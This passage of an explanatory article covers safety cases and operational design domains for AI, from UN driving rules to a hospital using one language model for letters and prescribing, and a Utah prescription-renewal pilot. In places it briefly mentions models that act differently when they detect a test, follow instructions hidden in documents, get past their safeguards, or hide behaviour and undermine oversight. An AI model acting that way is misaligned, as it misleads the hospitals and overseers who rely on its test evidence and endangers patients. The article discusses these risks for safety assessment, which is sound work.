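Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for handing control to a user. Their amendments would require the user to be physically able to reach the controls and to have responded appropriately. If the user is not ready when time runs out, the system would have to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Japan asked for work on end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to find out why a single model made a particular decision. The UK also found that UN Regulation No. 185 has no instructions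 for assessing some of its requirements.

The second phase of work begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The World Forum expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first vehicles approved under UN Regulation No. 185 may therefore be on the road for a year or more before the UN decides what they must do when a remote assistant does not answer.

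## Applying the idea to general-purpose AI models

The UN rules concern machines that all do one job, driving. A large language model, which produces text in response to instructions, has no fixed job. A hospital could use one model to draft letters, advise patients and operate the software that orders drugs. Mistakes in these tasks harm different people in different ways, so no single list of hazards fits the model. Developers often avoid naming a purpose for such models, and Habli points out this makes it harder to build in safety limits and collect evidence before deployment.

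### An ODD for AI systems

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI in general. The description has five categories:

- Application: the field of use, with 17 examples such as human health, law and finance.
- Users and agents: the people who use, own or supervise the system, those it makes judgements about, and those who supplied or labelled its data.
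- Vector: the part of the system through which harm can arise or spread, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface.
- Protected characteristics: age, disability, language, race and others.
- Assets: what the organisation needs to protect, including data, money and staff.

Assessors choose an application and then use the other categories to search for hazards. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf lists human health as the application, the training data as the vector and race as the characteristic. She rates the hazard 2B, the second-highest of four severity levels and the second-highest of five frequency levels. Assessors then add safeguards and rate the hazard again.

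Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model unless its use is bounded, because it has too many applications. Each intended use therefore needs its own assessment, just as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Experience with a much simpler component, an electric motor, supports this. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain that a car maker might fit the motor to each wheel or to an axle, and that analysing it for every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design.

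Khlaaf lists 16 kinds of people, six main vectors, 19 characteristics and seven assets, which makes 12,768 combinations to consider for each application. Most will be irrelevant to a given system, but the category "human health" covers everything from appointment reminders to surgery. The categories also don't cover what the system is allowed to do, such as read a patient's record or change it. They work better as a checklist for finding hazards than as a boundary that software could monitor, although Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories. The method doesn't specify how to estimate the likelihood of harm, so a rating such as 2B is largely a judgement.

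### What the human in the loop is for

Khlaaf objects to developers who claim that a system is safe because it has a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person is supposed to do. The proposed ODD therefore includes nine roles from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. A person may be there to correct errors, take over after a failure, explain decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, accept responsibility, stand in for human judgement, slow the process down, connect users to the system, or serve as a "warm body", whose presence mainly preserves a job.

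The safety case needs different evidence depending on whether the human operator's role is to be accountable or to correct errors. A doctor who signs every letter so that someone is accountable may not read any of them closely. If the safety case relies on the doctor to correct errors, the hospital has to measure how many errors the doctor finds.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest how to check whether people are carefully reviewing the proposals of AI agents, which are systems that can act as well as produce text. An organisation would record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It would also insert deliberate mistakes and block them before they could take effect. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings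 suggest.

### One model in two hospital jobs

Suppose a hospital uses the same language model to draft letters that a doctor must approve and to run an agent that changes prescriptions by itself.

| | Drafting aid | Prescribing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Doctors who know the patient | Doctors who set treatment goals, and nurses who act on the orders |
| Permissions | Read one patient's record and write a draft, but not send it | Read records and test results, and change the doses of listed drugs |
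| Surroundings | An office, with time to read the letter | Wards at all hours, with urgent cases and incomplete records |
| Hazards | A signed letter gives a wrong dose or omits an allergy | The agent orders ten times the dose, changes the wrong patient's drug or fails to reduce a dose |
| Required evidence | Error rates for each type of letter, the share of planted errors that doctors find, and proof that the software cannot send letters | Error rates for each type of change, tests of the dose limits, trials with missing or conflicting records, and drills for reversing an order |

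Suppose the model gets a dose wrong in one output out of 1,000 and handles 1,000 outputs a day in each job. If doctors catch 90% of the wrong doses in drafts, one wrong letter goes out every ten days. If they start to skim and catch only half, one goes out every two days. The agent places one wrong order every day. To match the careful doctors, its error rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent orders without an error, which means doctors checking every order for a month.

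Equal error rates would still not mean equal risk. A family doctor or pharmacist may question an error in a letter days later, while a nurse may give a wrong dose within the hour. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. On this measure, they consider an agent that only reads data less risky than an assistant that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval. The hospital could make the agent's orders easier to undo by delaying the release of non-urgent drugs. The drafting aid can also cause serious harm, because recommendations can have consequences even if the system does not carry them out (*AI-GRACE*, 2026).

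The description of the surroundings has to include what staff actually do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. The official procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the prescription later. A prescribing agent that relied on the electronic record would not detect the drug already being infused, and might increase the dose of another drug that interacts with it.

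### Users, tasks and tools that keep changing

A serious objection is that nobody can keep such a system within fixed bounds for long. Doctors may ask the drafting aid for a diagnosis, the vendor may replace the model, and the hospital's IT department may connect it to new software. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes agents built for one domain from general-purpose agents, which may edit files, run commands and use the internet. Hsu and colleagues accept that the domain of some companies' agent platforms is "open by construction". Staff at the payment company Stripe, for example, continually build and modify agents from more than 1,000 skills and tools. A thousand tools form 499,500 pairs, too many to test one by one.

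The main reply is that the organisation deploying the model can bound a particular application, even if the developer cannot bound the model. If the hospital gives the drafting aid no access to the ordering system, the aid cannot change a prescription, whatever anyone types. Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle to a whole platform, using software to limit what any agent built there can do. A single agent that exceeded the limit would disprove the claim that it holds for all of them.

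They also list events that cancel a claim of reliability, such as a new model that could behave differently or a tool that allows more serious actions. Their two sample claims expire after a month even if none of these events occurs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly treats every guarantee that depends on the ODD as invalid once an agent leaves the ODD.

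This reply works well for tools and permissions, which an administrator can list and switch off. It works less well for tasks, because a doctor can type anything into a text box, and a request for a letter can include a request for a diagnosis. Frequent changes to the model also make the evidence laborious to keep up to date. If the vendor replaced the model every month, the hospital would finish checking its 30,000 prescription changes just as the next version arrived.

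### Risks that remain in the model

Even an application with clear limits inherits risks from the model it is built on. Habli notes that organisations using general-purpose models often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. The hospital can test the drafting aid on its own letters, but it may be unable to find out why the model fails or where else it might fail.

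A second model that checks the first may share its weaknesses, as two similar detectors can. McDermid and colleagues consider this likely if both models were trained on the same data, so a checker could approve the dose error it was meant to catch.

A model that behaved differently when it detected a test would undermine the hospital's evidence, because a month of good results would be little evidence of how it would behave the next month. Other risks are outside the hospital's control, because limits on how it uses the drafting aid do not stop someone elsewhere from using the same model to plan a cyberattack. McDermid and colleagues compare risks of this kind to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together, because one failure can defeat several safeguards that engineers had treated as separate.

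### How the BIG Argument links the two cases

Habli and colleagues propose a way to connect evidence about the model with evidence about its use. Their BIG Argument (short for "balanced, integrated and grounded") has four parts:

1. The ethics argument covers whether the benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.
2. The system argument follows SACE and covers the hazards of the whole system in its surroundings, including the staff.
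3. The purpose-specific model argument follows AMLAS and covers a model's training and testing for one job.
4. The general-purpose model argument takes each dangerous capability in turn. Developers must show either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough.

The ethics argument depends on one or more system arguments, and each of those depends on arguments about the models in the system. If developers adapt a general-purpose model for one job, they can also use the general-purpose argument to support the purpose-specific one. For example, if the drafting aid looks up the hospital's drug guidelines before it writes, the developers would justify that step in the purpose-specific argument.

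Suppose tests show that the hospital's model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents. The drafting aid's safety case would have to address the risk of a false sentence in a letter that a doctor will read, while the prescribing agent's would have to address the risk of a change to a patient's dose. The hospital might accept the weakness in the drafting aid but bar the agent from reading documents from outside the hospital.

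A hazard in the hospital can also lead developers to change a model. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended a sudden, large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers retrained the model with information about the change in dose and a penalty for sudden, large changes, which reduced the figure to 8%. A hospital that rents a closed language model usually cannot retrain it like this and would have to enforce dose limits in its ordering software. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG Argument to organisations that build closed models into safety-critical systems.

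The BIG Argument shows where a finding about the model belongs, but engineers must still work out what it means for a particular use. McDermid and colleagues suggest combining such findings with the guide words of a hazard and operability study, such as "omission" and "too much", but describe this as a research problem. They also note that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards often succeed at rates in the tens of per cent, while safety engineers may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours. A high bypass rate matters less in a drafting aid that only hospital doctors can access than in an agent that reads messages from the public.

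The BIG Argument also suggests a limit to Khlaaf's claim. Nobody can calculate the risk to patients before knowing how a hospital will use a model, but developers can already test whether it hides its behaviour or undermines oversight. Habli and colleagues want developers to rule out both with high confidence, whatever the use, and to assess the risk of harm once they know the setting.

### Trials on real deployments

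There is little evidence yet from real deployments. Khlaaf illustrates the AI ODD with sample hazards, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies of complete safety cases. Hsu and colleagues have drafted sample claims for a coding agent and a financial-crime agent. Their next step is to describe real deployments, and one early test will be whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

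The closest practical example in medicine is a pilot in Utah, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions under a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The pilot covers patients with chronic conditions who are already on stable treatment, according to Medical Economics (2026). It excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory tests, and the AI must refer a patient to a physician if it detects worrying symptoms or a possible drug interaction. News From The States reports that the AI cannot issue new prescriptions or change treatment, so its permissions are narrower than those of the hypothetical prescribing agent.

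Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the company then has a random sample of about 10% checked, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. This staged approach is sensible, but 250 renewals without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. Later sampling could also miss rare errors. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

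In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Such a patient could meet every condition of the pilot, because a stable prescription may no longer be the right one. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate attacks.

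The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's health record. Such access could affect whether the pilot's limits work, because without it the AI cannot detect an interaction with a drug that the patient forgets to mention.
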